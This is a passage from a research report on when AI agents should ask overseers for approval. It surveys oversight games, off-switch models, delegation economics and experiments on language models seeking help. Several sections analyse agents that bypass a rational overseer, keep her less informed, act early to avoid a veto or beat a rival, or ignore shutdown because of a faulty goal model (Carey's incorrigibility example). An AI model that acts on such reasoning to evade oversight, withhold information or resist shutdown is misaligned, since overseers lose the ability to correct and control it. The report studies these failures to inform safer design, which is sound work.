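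The other main experiment uses 144 tasks based on ToolEmu, a benchmark of scenarios in which a user's instructions to an AI assistant leave out something important. In one task, a user hosting a party wants the assistant to open a smart lock to everyone invited by email, starting at 8 PM, but doesn't say which emails count as invitations or when the access should end. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 turn each task into a small decision problem with about two or three risky steps. They then trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model on 114 of the tasks, one to play the agent and one to play the human, and tested them on the other 30.

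| | Asks or oversees at risky steps, start of training | Risky steps, after training | Safe steps, start of training | Safe steps, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model playing the agent | about 85% | 99.4% | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| Model playing the human | about 85% | 99.8% | 40–50% | 2.7% |

The models could already recognise most of the risky steps, so training mainly taught them not to ask about the safe ones. This greatly affects the payoff. In the smart-lock task, the expected payoff is −32 for never asking and about −18 for asking at every step.

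However, these were easy cases. At the step where the assistant sets how long the guests' access lasts, acting alone has an expected loss of 30, while asking and overseeing have a combined loss of 6. The description of that step also includes the fact that the user gave no end time. Oversight always prevents the harm in this experiment, whereas real overseers miss things. So the experiment is evidence that two models can learn to coordinate, but not that they would handle close decisions well or that a person would play the human's part as reliably.

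The game also doesn't model how asking too many questions makes the answers worse. In the game, the hundredth look costs the overseer as much as the first and is just as accurate. Yet a plain-language summary of *The Oversight Game* gives worse answers as the reason for not asking too often.

### A question that would change nothing

In the Oversight Game, both players can see the situation they are in. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, only the agent knows how good its proposed action is, and only the overseer knows what she wants. She can't inspect the action, so when she oversees, she has to decide based on what she already believes.

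In the paper's example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors show a partly collapsed bracket that the operator can't see from the floor. The table lists each possible result, its value to the operator, and how likely it is.

| Result | Value to the operator | If the rack is hazardous | If the rack is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stack topples | −1,000 | 70% | 0% |
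| The robot drops the item | −700 | 20% | 0% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0% | 15% |
| 30% faster pick | +500 | 0% | 80% |
| **Expected value** | | **−840** | **+430** |

The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the rack is hazardous. She therefore values the retrieval at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it go ahead. She would stop it only if she put the chance of a hazard above 430/1,270, or about 0.34.

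The robot knows that the rack is hazardous but doesn't know how much the operator minds the damage. It thinks there is a 50% chance that she has the values in the table and a 50% chance that she would want the retrieval either way. Asking her lowers the payoff by 100. If an operator who minds the damage would stop the retrieval when asked, asking is worthwhile when the chance that she minds exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. The robot puts that chance at 50%, so it should ask.

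But this operator wouldn't stop the retrieval, because her probability of 30% is below her threshold of 34%. The robot foresees that she would approve and that asking would lose 100 for nothing, so it doesn't ask, and the stack most likely comes down. This happens even though the robot has the same payoff as the operator, and she would have stopped it if she had known what it knew about the danger. The same thing happens whenever the robot's probability is above 12% and hers is no higher than 34%.

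### Questions as signals

The failure disappears if both players understand that the robot asks only when the rack is hazardous. When the robot asks, the operator then infers that the retrieval would lose 840 on average, and she stops it. Her earlier estimate of 30% no longer affects whether the robot should ask. This understanding is worth an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per retrieval across sound and hazardous racks and both kinds of operator.

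The network agent could use questions in the same way by paging the engineer only when its automatic test raises a warning. She could then infer from the page that the fix has a 40% chance of being bad instead of 10%, which is above the threshold of about 17% at which a fix is worth stopping. If the agent paged her about every fix, she could infer nothing from a page, and she would approve the fix unless she had other information or investigated.

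The rarer the hazards, the more selective the agent has to be. Suppose the robot asks about every hazardous rack and some sound ones. At a 30% hazard rate, the operator will still stop the retrieval when asked, as long as the robot asks about fewer than 84% of the sound racks. At a 5% hazard rate, the limit is about 10%. Within these limits, she also stops every sound retrieval the robot asks about. An unnecessary question therefore takes time and makes the next question less convincing.

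A real agent could tell the operator that the bracket is broken, and if she knew that the agent shared her goal, she would have reason to believe it. The model fits better where an interface shows only a request for approval, or where the overseer can't understand the explanation.

Even without such an understanding, the operator may learn from what happens. If the same rack stays hazardous and the robot keeps fetching from it, 90% of retrievals end with a toppled stack or a dropped item, which never happens with a sound rack. She therefore finds out after 1.1 retrievals on average, at an expected loss of 840 each. Learning from subtler evidence takes much longer. If she initially put the probability of a hazard at 5% and each result gave her 0.1 nats of evidence on average, she would need to see at least about 23 harmful retrievals before she was willing to step in.

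The robot can also ask when it knows she will approve, so that she takes the question into account next time. This is better than never asking if the chance that she minds the damage exceeds 0.12/γ, or about 0.13 at a discount factor of 0.9. The threshold is slightly above 0.12 because the first question has no benefit until the next round, when that benefit is discounted. Whether asking early is better than letting her learn from accidents, and how best to combine the two, are open problems.

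### When an agent bypasses a rational overseer

In the original off-switch game, the overseer knows everything relevant, so an agent that shares her goal never has a reason to bypass her if asking doesn't lower the payoff. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that such an agent can have a reason to bypass her when each side has private information, even if she is perfectly rational. The table gives the payoffs in the earlier file-deletion example, in which the user knows only the row and the assistant knows only the column.

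| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks, 1.75 if it runs code for version 1.0 without asking, and 2 if it can tell her which version its code fits. When it asks only about code for version 2.0, its questions work as signals like the robot's.

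Always asking is optimal if the user knows everything the assistant knows, and the assistant never needs to ask if it knows everything the user knows. The researchers construct counterexamples showing that, between these extremes, the assistant does not necessarily ask more as the user learns more, or less as it learns more itself.

In one, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B.

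| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, she blocks the code on both 1.0 and 1.1, because running it would lose 0.75 on average. The assistant asks every time, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, she can block type B on 1.0, where it loses 5, and allow it on 1.1, where it gains 3. That rule is wrong for type A, and she can't tell which type she is approving, so the assistant runs type A without asking and asks only about type B. The average payoff rises to 1.33, and the assistant asks half as often.

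The full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* has similar examples in which what the assistant can see, or what the user can tell it, changes. In each, the assistant asks twice as often after the change.

| Change | Share of cases in which the assistant asks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A bug-fixing assistant learns to tell "some" bugs from "many" | 33% → 67% | 1.67 → 1.83 |
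| The user can send the assistant one of two messages before it decides | 20% → 40% | 1 → 1.3 |

Giving the assistant more messages to choose from can also make it ask less often. The researchers describe a case in which an assistant that can't send informative messages always asks. If it can choose between two messages, it can do best by asking in only a fraction of cases, and the researchers can adjust the example to make that fraction as small as they like. Always asking does equally well under the payoffs they give if the assistant uses its messages differently, but slightly raising one payoff breaks the tie. With three messages, the assistant can report everything it sees and can go back to asking every time.

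More information or communication never lowers the payoff as long as both players choose the best joint plan. It gives them new ways to tell when the action should go ahead, and the best of these ways may require the agent to ask more questions or fewer. A designer who gives an overseer a better dashboard should therefore expect better decisions, but not necessarily more requests for approval.

Better decisions aren't even guaranteed if the user, like the warehouse operator, ignores what a question implies. In another example, the user's computer is in one of three states. Running the code gains 1 in the first state and loses 4 in the third. In the second, it gains 2 or loses 3, depending on something only the assistant can see. If the user can tell all three states apart, she allows the code only in the first, because it would lose 0.5 on average in the second, and the average payoff is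 0.33. If she can recognise only the third state, she allows the code in the other two. The assistant then asks for her approval if the code would gain 2 in the second state and switches itself off if it would lose 3, which raises the average payoff to 0.5. An assistant that shares her goal can therefore have a reason to keep her less informed.

Better coordination would avoid this but may be hard to achieve. Finding the best joint plan is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. If the user ignores what the agent's questions imply, both players' policies are easy to compute, but the result may be worse. A simple convention that both sides know, such as asking only after a warning, may be more realistic than expecting them to find the best plan.

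All these examples assume that asking questions carries no penalty, that the players share a payoff, and that they play only once. The researchers do not say how often such cases arise in practice. They also point out that the shared payoff may omit some of what the user cares about, so an assistant that bypasses her to maximise it could still do something she would object to.

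## Acting first to avoid a veto or to beat a rival

An agent may act before its overseer answers because waiting is bad for both of them, because it expects a veto it doesn't want, or because a rival may move first. The result looks the same to the engineer, who wakes up to find the fix in place. If she could answer every question instantly and without effort, an agent worried about delay or a rival would ask first, since asking would no longer slow it down. An agent that expects an unwelcome veto would still have a reason to act without asking.

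### A private benefit from acting

Suppose the network agent gets a private benefit B from applying any fix, which the engineer doesn't share, perhaps because its training rewarded it for closing faults whether or not the repair held up. A good fix is now worth 10 + B to the agent, a bad one is worth −50 + B, and leaving the fault alone is still worth 0. One of the guarantees in *The Oversight Game* excludes this case.

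Acting without asking is worth 4 + B to this agent. If it asks, the engineer approves a share 0.1 + 0.8q of its fixes, so asking is worth 14q − 5 + B × (0.1 + 0.8q). With free and instant answers, the agent asks if

**B < (14q − 9)/(0.9 − 0.8q)**

The top of the fraction is what her answer is worth to both of them, and the bottom is the chance of a veto.

| Engineer's accuracy (q) | Chance of a veto | The agent asks if B is below |
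|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 34% | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 26% | 8.5 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 20 |
| 1 | 10% | 50 |

When the engineer is always right, the limit is 50, the loss from a bad fix. An agent with B above 50 would rather see a bad fix go through than no fix at all. The limit drops quickly as the engineer gets less accurate, because she then vetoes some good fixes too, and the agent loses 10 + B each time.

Costs and conflicting goals together lower the limit, which falls from 20 to 8.3 if q is 0.9, the query cost is 0.6 and the engineer takes three hours to answer. The limit is higher when the agent is less confident. An agent that is only 50% sure of its fix keeps asking until B reaches 44, because unreviewed fixes would lose 20 on average and the agent still shares that loss.

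Now take an agent that cares only about B. It gains nothing from asking unless acting without approval carries a penalty. If p is the chance that the fix is good, the chance of a veto is

**p + q × (1 − 2p)**

The probability of a veto rises with q exactly when p is below one half, so a more accurate engineer is more likely to veto an action that is probably bad and less likely to veto one that is probably good.

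Suppose the penalty for acting without approval is 60% of B, and the fix has only a 30% chance of being right. An engineer who is right 70% of the time vetoes 58% of such fixes, so the agent asks her first. If training raises her accuracy to 90%, she vetoes 66%, the agent stops asking, and her expected payoff falls from −8.4 to −32. A penalty of at least B would keep the agent asking at any level of accuracy.

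This reversal occurs only if the agent puts very little weight on the overseer's payoff. In the mixed case, where the agent's payoff is U + B, better accuracy always makes asking more attractive if B is below 50.

### An agent that is wrong about the goal

An agent with a mistaken model of what the overseer wants can also ignore a veto, even if it has nothing to gain privately. Carey (2017) shows this with a small game in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from her behaviour.) The agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 to the human and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to her. The human knows which it is, and a working agent can learn it from her orders. But there is a 10% chance that a programming error has flipped a sign, so that the agent values the bad outcome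 at +54 instead of −50.

The faulty agent takes the risky option whatever she orders, because it values both possible outcomes at more than 1. In 5% of games this loses her 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2 to her, so her expected value is negative whatever she does.

An off switch doesn't change this if the agent decides whether to obey. The faulty agent expects 2 or 54 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, so nothing it learns from her order would change its choice. It behaves like an agent that gets a private benefit of 104 only when the action is bad. As with fully updated deference, more evidence doesn't help, because the agent interprets all of it with the same faulty model.

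If the programmers instead hard-code the agent to shut down on command, the human can order the safe option and shut the agent down if it does anything else. That is worth 0.9 on average. But the faulty agent still has an incentive to stay out of situations where the switch works. Carey tries two ways of paying it not to:

- A reward of 100 for shutting down is too attractive. A working agent then shuts itself down too, and the game is worth 0.
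- A reward equal to what the agent would have expected from continuing makes it nearly indifferent. It accepts the switch if avoiding it costs 0.01, and avoids it if doing so gains 0.01.

Milli and colleagues test for a faulty model by having the robot obey at first, but this test can miss such errors. Carey imagines a robot that records a better action and a worse one as the same action. Its predictions look perfect during the test, but afterwards it picks the worse action every time.

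Carey made up the payoffs and the 10% error rate, so the game doesn't show how common such failures would be, but it illustrates how much the off-switch theorems depend on a correct model of the human's goals. Carey prefers an agent with a small shutdown module and no incentive to remove it. The module would be simple enough for programmers to verify and would work even if much of the remaining code were wrong. Carey thought this was feasible but didn't build one.

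### Who really decides

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. In their model, a subordinate gains privately from his own proposals, and he and his superior each spend effort to find out which project is best. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If she doesn't, she approves whatever the subordinate recommends, since on average his choice is better for her than doing nothing. He then has real authority, although she could have overruled him.

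A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, so more of their proposals go through unexamined. Aghion and Tirole find that the best-run firm overloads its superiors, to the point where adding one more subordinate would lose money if nobody changed their behaviour. Overload commits a superior to interfering less, which encourages subordinates to work harder at finding good projects. A promise to work less wouldn't be credible, because she could always come back to the office.

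That argument probably doesn't apply to AI agents. It assumes that a subordinate investigates less when he expects to be overruled, and a program may not behave that way. If the agent works equally hard either way, an overloaded supervisor loses control without getting more initiative from the agent.

Urgency also shifts real authority. Suppose a product will be obsolete after a time T, and the superior can delay its launch while she checks the proposal. Let α be the average profit from the subordinate's proposal as a share of the best possible profit, and h the rate at which she would initially discover the best project. Ignoring discounting, she approves without checking if

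**T ≤ α/((1 − α) × h)**

With α at 0.8 and h at 0.5 a month, she immediately approves any product with a life of eight months or less. The subordinate still asks and she still answers, so counting his requests would not reveal that she has lost control. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI systems that select and frame a manager's options, which can give the systems real authority while the manager keeps the formal sign-off.

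A superior's right to overrule can also lead a subordinate to withhold information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate with information that would help his superior investigate compares the share of his private benefit he would keep under her preferred project with his chance of finding his own preferred project and getting it approved. If he would keep half of the benefit but has an 80% chance of finding his own project, he does better to say nothing. When their interests are close enough, he prefers her to be well informed.

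### When to delegate

If vetoes have these side effects, an overseer might do better to let the agent decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent, rather than ask for its advice and then decide, as long as their conflict of interest is small compared with the principal's uncertainty.

In a standard example from this literature, a network needs extra capacity, and the amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent knows the amount but always wants 0.1 more than the network needs. The overseer's loss is the square of the difference between the capacity added and the capacity needed.

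| How they decide | Overseer's average loss |
|---|---|
| She decides without hearing from the agent | 0.083 |
| The agent reports, then she decides | 0.031 |
| The agent decides freely | 0.010 |
| The agent decides, up to a limit of 0.9 | 0.0087 |

Reports work poorly because she knows the agent wants to exaggerate. It can credibly tell her only whether the need is above or below 0.3. If she lets the agent decide freely, she loses only the square of the bias, so delegating is better than deciding by herself until the bias reaches about 0.29.

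Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually lowers the principal's payoff unless the conflict is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino, 2007) reached the opposite conclusion from a different model. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) attributes the disagreement to what happens after a veto. If a veto in the capacity example automatically sets the amount at 0.9, the agent never proposes more than that and the overseer has no reason to veto anything less. She then gets the best result in the table. If she could replace a proposal with any amount, she would cut each one by 0.1. The agent would anticipate this and inflate its proposals, and her loss would return to about 0.031.

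In *Delegation and Communication* (Arve and Honryo, 2015), the more likely the principal is to be reachable, the smaller the range of decisions she should let the agent make independently. With two identical agents, she does best to be always available to one and to leave the other entirely alone. This is odd but useful advice for an engineer who can't answer every agent.

The network fix differs from the capacity example in two ways. First, it is a yes-or-no decision. According to *Accept or Reject*, advice and delegation give the same outcome for such decisions if the principal has no information of her own. An engineer who knows nothing the agent doesn't would follow its recommendation. Second, this engineer may know about the deliberate exception, and the case for delegation assumes that the agent is better informed. Aghion and Tirole likewise advise superiors to keep control of the matters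 they know best.

### When a rival may move first

An agent that shares its overseer's goal completely can still act early because of a competitor. Suppose another team's agent may apply its own, inferior fix to the same network, which would be worth −10. If the engineer is right 90% of the time and questions are free, asking is worthwhile only if

**7.6 × (1 − s) − 10 × s > 4**

where s is the chance that the rival moves before she answers. The limit is about 20%. If the rival is equally likely to move at any moment and takes four hours on average, the engineer's own average has to be under about an hour, assuming she too is equally likely to answer at any moment.

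The rival may be making the same calculation. If it stops asking its own overseer, it can act sooner, which leaves the network agent less time to ask. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives the example of two nations whose AI systems both detect a threat to the undersea cable network. Each system can act, wait for human approval or shut down. The table lists the row system's payoff first.

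| | Other acts | Other waits | Other shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **Waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **Shuts down** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the other system is off, each system would wait, because waiting yields 5 and acting yields 4. When both are on, there are two equilibria. In one, both wait and get 6 each. In the other, both act and get 3 each, and neither gains by switching to waiting, because a system that waits while the other acts gets only 2.

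With these payoffs, a system should wait unless it thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that the other will act. Slow human approval lowers that threshold. If the delay reduces every payoff from waiting by 0.9, a system on its own would still wait, because waiting would yield 4.1 and acting 4. But with a rival, it should act if it thinks there is more than about a 37% chance that the other will act. Developers who make pessimistic assumptions about an adversary could easily estimate a higher chance than that.

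*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar motive among AI companies, which it calls "benevolent preemption". A company that believes its rivals are less careful may feel obliged to act before they do. Each company can believe this about the others, though they can't all be right, and the resulting race raises the risk for everyone.

Agrawal and colleagues also study agents that share a payoff but hold different beliefs about it. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that would each defer alone also defer together, however many there are. This can fail if the combined value differs even slightly from the sum. An agent defers only if it would defer on a single action worth its *marginal contribution*, which is the value its action adds once the other agent has acted.

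In the network fix example, the agent's belief about the fix's value is a bell curve with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 18. A lone agent asks a noisily rational engineer as long as her noise, β, is below 40.5. If another agent has already applied a second fix, and the two together are worth 4 more than the sum of their separate values, the mean rises to 8 and the limit falls to about 20. An engineer with a β of 30 is then no longer worth asking. If the engineer is perfectly rational, the problem disappears, because waiting is never worse than acting. In the cable crisis, however, better human judgement alone wouldn't remove the bad equilibrium, because the two nations have different payoffs.

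Competition doesn't always weaken deference. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models a cybersecurity agent that faces an attacker and can ask a human who has seen the attacker's move. Almost any uncertainty about the relevant payoffs is enough to make the agent ask if the human is rational and shares its goal, but it never strictly prefers to ask if she answers at random. However, the attacker gains nothing while the agent waits for her answer, so the model leaves out the time pressure that matters in the cable crisis.

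They also find that when two agents are unsure whether their interests conflict, an agent becomes less inclined to ask as the human becomes more rational, though only over part of the range. The effect doesn't appear when each agent has the same best move whatever the other does.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest rewarding deference. In the cable crisis, giving a system a reward of slightly more than 1 for waiting would make waiting its best choice whatever the other system did. But neither nation would want to give its system that reward unless it expected the other nation to do the same, because a system that waits while its rival acts leaves its nation with 2 instead of 3.

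## How language-model agents respond to the price of asking

In the models described so far, an agent asks less often when asking costs more, and more often when its overseer is more accurate. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do the same, using a quiz in which simple arithmetic gives the right decision.

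Each question has four possible answers. A model can pick one or consult an expert, whose answer then counts as its own. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, whoever gives it. Consulting the expert costs a fixed fee plus a waiting cost, which here is a single deduction and not a rate per hour, and both apply even if the expert is wrong. The prompt states the expert's accuracy and both costs. To get the highest expected score, the model should consult the expert only if

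**confidence in its own answer < expert's accuracy − fee − waiting cost**

For example, a model that is 70% sure of its answer should pay a fee of 0.1 to consult a 95% accurate expert if the waiting cost is under 0.15.

The researchers gave 2,291 questions from MMLU-Redux, a benchmark of academic subjects, to seven models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered every question under 54 combinations of three expert accuracies, three fees and six waiting costs. The researchers measured each model's confidence separately, from the probabilities it gave the four answers when no expert was available, and corrected for miscalibration.

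### Asking at a guaranteed loss

At the highest setting, waiting for the expert deducts 1.5 points, so even a correct expert answer scores at most −0.5, while the model's own answer scores 0 if it is wrong. Asking is therefore the wrong choice however unsure the model is. All seven models still asked, at rates from 20.8% to 94.1%. The table compares the models with the expected-score rule, and each range covers all seven.

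| | Expected-score rule | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Change in asking when the waiting cost rises from 0 to 0.1 | −15.6 to −10.1 points | −0.6 to +14.4 points |
| Change in asking when a free expert's accuracy rises from 60% to 95% | +42.0 to +72.4 points | −4.3 to +5.6 points |
| Share of questions asked at a waiting cost of 0.8 | 0% | 20.3% to 96.2% |
| Share of questions asked at a waiting cost of 1.5 | 0% | 20.8% to 94.1% |

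Introducing the smallest waiting cost raised the rate of asking by 12 points or more in four of the models. The expert's stated accuracy had almost no effect on how often models asked, though four models asked slightly less often when it was higher.

The models did respond to their own uncertainty. When waiting was free, they asked on 38% to 98% of the tenth of questions they were least confident about, and on 0% to 52% of those they were most confident about. They therefore follow the side of the inequality that depends on their own confidence and mostly ignore the other side. For a network agent, this would mean paging an engineer who is right 60% of the time about as often as one who is right 95% of the time. Paging the first engineer loses 0.6 compared with applying the fix, before counting the query cost, while not paging the second forgoes 4.3.

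You et al. chose these seven models partly because they sometimes asked and sometimes didn't when help was free, so the sample leaves out models that nearly always do one or the other. A wider test with no fixed fee covered 46 models from nine developers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. At the highest waiting cost, 28 of the 46 clearly asked on more than 5% of questions, and 16 of those asked on more than half. The problem is common but not universal. The response format varied between models, so the test is a poor basis for ranking them.

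### Why the price has so little effect

In a separate test with no quiz questions, all seven models correctly identified the stated cost at least 97% of the time and could almost always tell which of two numbers was larger. But when they had to work out from the accuracies and the cost whether answering or asking would score higher, they were right on only 58.5% to 69% of trials. Always choosing the same action would have been right on 50%. When the researchers supplied both expected scores, the models were right on 83.4% to 99.7% of trials.

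Arithmetic can't fully explain this, though. In one version of the quiz, the researchers stated the expected score for consulting the expert, so the model only had to compare it with its own confidence. Introducing a small cost still raised the rate of asking in all seven models, by 0.7 to 12 percentage points. In another version, waiting didn't affect the score, and the prompt only added that the expert would reply after 0 seconds. That raised the rate in five of the seven models, by up to 23 percentage points. Perhaps any extra text about the expert draws a model's attention to the option of asking, even when the text is a reason not to.

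The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning mode and read each decision from the first token of the response, so the models couldn't work through the arithmetic first. A model that reasons at length might do better. The researchers hadn't trained the models to earn points before the test either, so the points had no consequences for them. The quiz therefore shows how well models follow a stated scoring rule, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do before deleting a database.

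The expert's help also differs from an overseer's, because the expert supplies a whole answer that the model can't overrule, while an overseer approves or rejects something the agent has already proposed. Asking too often is a safer mistake than asking too rarely, at least until the overseer gets tired or the queue gets long.

### Training the decision, or taking it away from the model

You and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models to follow the expected-score rule. They measured *regret*, the expected score a model loses by choosing the worse option. On new questions with waiting costs in the training range, regret fell by 59% to 87%, from 0.100–0.129 points per question to 0.016–0.041. With waiting costs above that range, regret fell in two models but rose in the third.

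Training also made decisions less consistent. An expert who is 95% accurate and costs 0.2 is worth the same as one who is 85% accurate and costs 0.1, so a model should treat them alike. The researchers compared decisions across sets of three equivalent offers. The models gave mixed decisions on 5% to 10% of the sets before training and on 11% to 31% afterwards.

This inconsistency is probably less serious than it looks, because a model that ignores the terms is perfectly consistent. The researchers trained one model with the waiting cost held constant, and its decisions were inconsistent on fewer than 1% of the sets. But on almost every question, that model's decision stayed the same whether the terms got better or worse. Some of the new inconsistency may therefore come from models that have started to respond to the terms, but unevenly. The inconsistency would still matter to a designer,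 since an agent might ask or not depending on whether the interface describes a cost as a fee or a delay.

Another solution is to let an external program decide when to ask. In a second task, eight models answered 2,000 trivia questions and could call on a larger model that was right 64% of the time. You et al. collected each model's own answer and the larger model's answer to every question, then had a program choose between them using the expected-score rule. This earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. Both methods chose from the same stored answers, so the gain comes entirely from better decisions about when to ask.

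The external rule worked about equally well when it used each model's overall accuracy, which is easier to measure, instead of its confidence on each question. But all wrong trivia answers are equally bad. An overall success rate wouldn't help the network agent tell a routine fix from one that touches a deliberate exception.

### Calculating the value of a question

An external program can also estimate what a particular question is worth. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the formula from the start of this report to language models, with the model itself estimating the probabilities. At each turn, their program does the following:

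1. It has the model assign a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It has the model suggest a few questions with a fixed set of possible answers.
3. For each question, the model predicts how likely each answer is and how it would change the probabilities.
4. The program calculates the expected payoff of the best action after each answer, averages these payoffs, and subtracts the payoff of the best action now and the cost of the question.
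5. If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

The usual alternative is to have the agent ask whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, say 90%. This rule ignores the stakes. Suppose the network agent is 90% sure of each of two fixes. Either would gain 10 if right, but the first would lose 50 if wrong and the second only 1. A perfect answer is worth 5 for the first fix and 0.1 for the second, so at a query cost of 0.6 the agent should ask only about the first.

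Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on three kinds of task:

- **Twenty Questions.** The agent identifies one of 100 animals, for a payoff of 1, or diagnoses one of 15 diseases from real doctor–patient chats, for a payoff of 10.
- **Flights.** The agent sees five of a user's past choices and predicts which of three new flights the user will prefer.
- **Shopping.** The agent buys a product after the researchers have removed details such as size or colour from the request.

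They compared it with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when needed, and using confidence thresholds. By their count, it matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The table shows how Gemini's results on Twenty Questions changed with the cost of a question.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative, after tuning |
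|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

The method clearly beats the alternatives when the cost of asking is low, even though they were tuned for each cost. But at the two highest costs it does worse than the best alternative, and at 0.20 it does worse than an agent that never asks. If its probabilities were accurate, an agent that asks only when it expects a net gain should do at least as well, on average, as one that never asks. Unless the result is due to chance, the model must have overestimated the value of some answers. Choosing the question with the highest estimated value makes this more likely, because that question often has the most inflated estimate. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases, where the stakes are higher, than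 for animals.

### When the user can correct the agent afterwards

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add the option of acting first. Their system, REVOIR, writes out several guesses about what the user wants and has a language model score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's reply to each of several possible questions and estimates how good its next action would be after that reply. If the user can correct the agent, it also simulates acting immediately, being corrected and trying again. REVOIR asks only if

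**value of acting after an answer − cost of the question and answer > value of acting now, including any later correction**

The researchers compared REVOIR with two other methods on 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. One was a version of REVOIR that maximises information gain, meaning that it asks whatever would most reduce its uncertainty. The other asks until its uncertainty is low enough. With GPT-5.4-mini, when the first answer was final, both gave answers about as good as REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Much of the information they gathered therefore had little effect on the answer.

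The researchers then let users correct a wrong answer. In tests with a small Llama model, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed less help overall, counting both questions and corrections, while the other methods needed more help than before. REVOIR had in effect learned the rule for reversible actions described earlier, that acting first is better when a mistake is easy to correct.

A household task called ADAPT tests whether an agent can prepare meals while respecting preferences it hasn't been told about, such as using non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model that the benchmark's creators had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about 6 points higher than an agent that always asked. Without the examples, REVOIR asked an eleventh as many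 questions as that agent but only matched its score, so the examples probably account for the lead. The penalty for each question was just 0.0005, so these results are little guide to how REVOIR responds to a high penalty.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried giving more reasoning time to an ordinary ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting. At reasoning settings above "low", GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and other reasoning models showed a similar trend. The extra reasoning seemed to go into writing a better answer rather than considering whether the request was clear.

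These agents asked too little, whereas the models tested by You and colleagues asked too much. Reasoning mode was off in the quiz, which may partly explain this, but the tasks also differ. The quiz offers an expert who knows the answer, while an ambiguous request may look clear to a model that has already settled on one reading. Neither group of models reliably adjusted its questions to the value of an answer. The models trained on the Oversight Game's tool-use tasks did learn to ask mostly at risky steps, but the risks there were easy to recognise.

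The users in the REVOIR experiments were language models. Human judges agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, which supports using it for comparisons. But a simulated user doesn't get annoyed or need sleep, and the researchers set the cost of its time, as in the purchasing study with a shared human.

### Pauses and interruptions in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines agents used in products, where their questions take up real people's time. It draws on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

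People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed.

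That interpretation is plausible but not certain. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. Not all interruptions are vetoes. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many mistakes went unnoticed.

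Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It asked more often than people interrupted it, and the gap grew with task complexity. This fits the prediction that an agent asks more when it is less sure. But when Anthropic classified why Claude stopped, only 11% of the stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, which is what this report means by asking. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches.

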